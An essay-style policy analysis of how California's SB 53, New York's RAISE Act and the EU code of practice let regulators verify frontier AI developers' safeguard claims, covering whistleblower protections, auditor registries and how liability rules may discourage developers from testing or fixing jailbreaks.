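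SB 53 gives California weak powers to check developers' evidence, although GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it as a law under which companies disclose their evidence and government bodies can verify it. The law does not let the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) test a model or demand its classifier logs. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents to the office. Developers also send the office summaries of risks from using their models internally. The Attorney General can seek records in an investigation or a lawsuit, but first needs some reason to suspect a false claim.

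That reason is most likely to come from an employee. An engineer who knows that a published recall figure came from the best of ten tests, for example, can be a better source than an inspector. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation of the act. They can report directly to the Attorney General, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. New York's amended act has no equivalent protection, and California's doesn't solve the problems of outside researchers who find jailbreaks.

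The public will learn little about individual developers from the incident reports. California's law requires the state's annual summary to be anonymised and aggregated. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first is due a year later.

### Where a description is enough

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" applying safeguards, reviewing whether they are adequate and using outsiders to test them. New York's law requires a detailed description of how the developer "handles" these things. Neither law sets a minimum recall, a number of hours that a safeguard must withstand attack, or a maximum false-positive rate. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments, but it appears that it can lawfully report that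 they were not involved at all.

The description is partly binding, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law. If a developer promises 200 hours of expert red teaming before each release and carries out 50, the Attorney General can sue. The developer can avoid this by promising only "appropriate" testing. The original RAISE text would have limited such vagueness by requiring enough detail for a third party to readily check compliance. A developer may also weaken an existing promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

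The EU code comes closest to requiring proof. Signatories must test how well their safeguards work, including whether people can get around them. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches and finds no suitable evaluator. But the code doesn't specify how many hours a safeguard should last. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the code as requiring "measurable" risk tiers, but developers define those tiers mainly by what a model can do. A developer could therefore define precisely when a model becomes dangerous but only loosely when its safeguards are good enough.

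Two California laws signed in September 2026 will regulate the people who check AI companies. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other requires a registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which unregistered people may not perform covered audits (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could confirm that a developer followed its red-teaming procedure without finding out whether a skilled attacker can break the classifier. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards were ready.

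The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act. Developers would engage a verifier to check their compliance with their own frameworks. This would catch broken promises, but developers would still choose both the verifier and the standard.

On November 18, California's government recommended going further, though the recommendations are not yet law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, expand incident reporting, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. If the baseline included a measurable standard for safeguards, developers would for the first time have to prove to California that theirs work. They would still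 not have to prove this if the standard required only a documented testing process.

### When a test record becomes evidence in court

A developer that tests its safeguards thoroughly will produce a written record of their weaknesses, which someone harmed through the model may later use in a lawsuit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that keeping such a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They argue that a developer may therefore prefer not to respond to a jailbreak report.

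One common test of negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a red team reports a 1% chance that a jailbreak will lead to $1 billion in damage, and a fix would cost $5 million. The expected damage is $10 million, so a developer that skips the fix looks negligent. Without the report, the injured person would have to establish the probability some other way.

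Bans on false statements can strengthen this incentive to avoid testing. An internal test that contradicts a public claim is the best evidence that the developer did not make the claim in good faith. A developer that never ran the test can plead ignorance, though it would still have to show that its statement was reasonable. But courts can also find a company negligent for failing to look for a danger it should have known about, so liability sometimes encourages testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't document a case where fear of lawsuits stopped a developer from responding. xAI's automated reply to a report of a chemical-weapons jailbreak fits their argument, but a small or disorganised safety team could also explain it.

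Developers care about liability. In April 2026, OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would limit liability for mass harm linked to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against it, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI later withdrew its support after a public backlash. Such a broad limit would reduce the legal risk that internal records create for a company, but it would also remove much of the financial reason to fix the problems they document.

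Protecting reports of mistakes is a narrower remedy. US pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. US hospitals can share analyses of medical errors with patient-safety organisations under a legal privilege, but courts can still obtain the patient's ordinary medical record. US federal courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so retraining a classifier after a jailbreak need not count as an admission of negligence.

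One objection is that protecting reports from use in court can shield negligence. A developer might send every embarrassing test through the protected channel, leave the jailbreak unfixed and then keep the results from the people it harmed. Protection should therefore cover the report but not the underlying facts, and it should lapse if the developer does not act. Suppose a developer learns of a universal jailbreak on March 1, reports it on March 3 and has until March 31 to fix it. If an attacker uses the jailbreak on March 10, the victims cannot use the report in court. If the developer has still done nothing when another attacker uses it in August, the victims can use the report. The dates would be hard to dispute if an outside clearinghouse recorded when the developer received the warning.

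Neither state has adopted such a bargain. Both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but their laws don't bar using them in lawsuits, so a plaintiff can still ask for the developer's copy.
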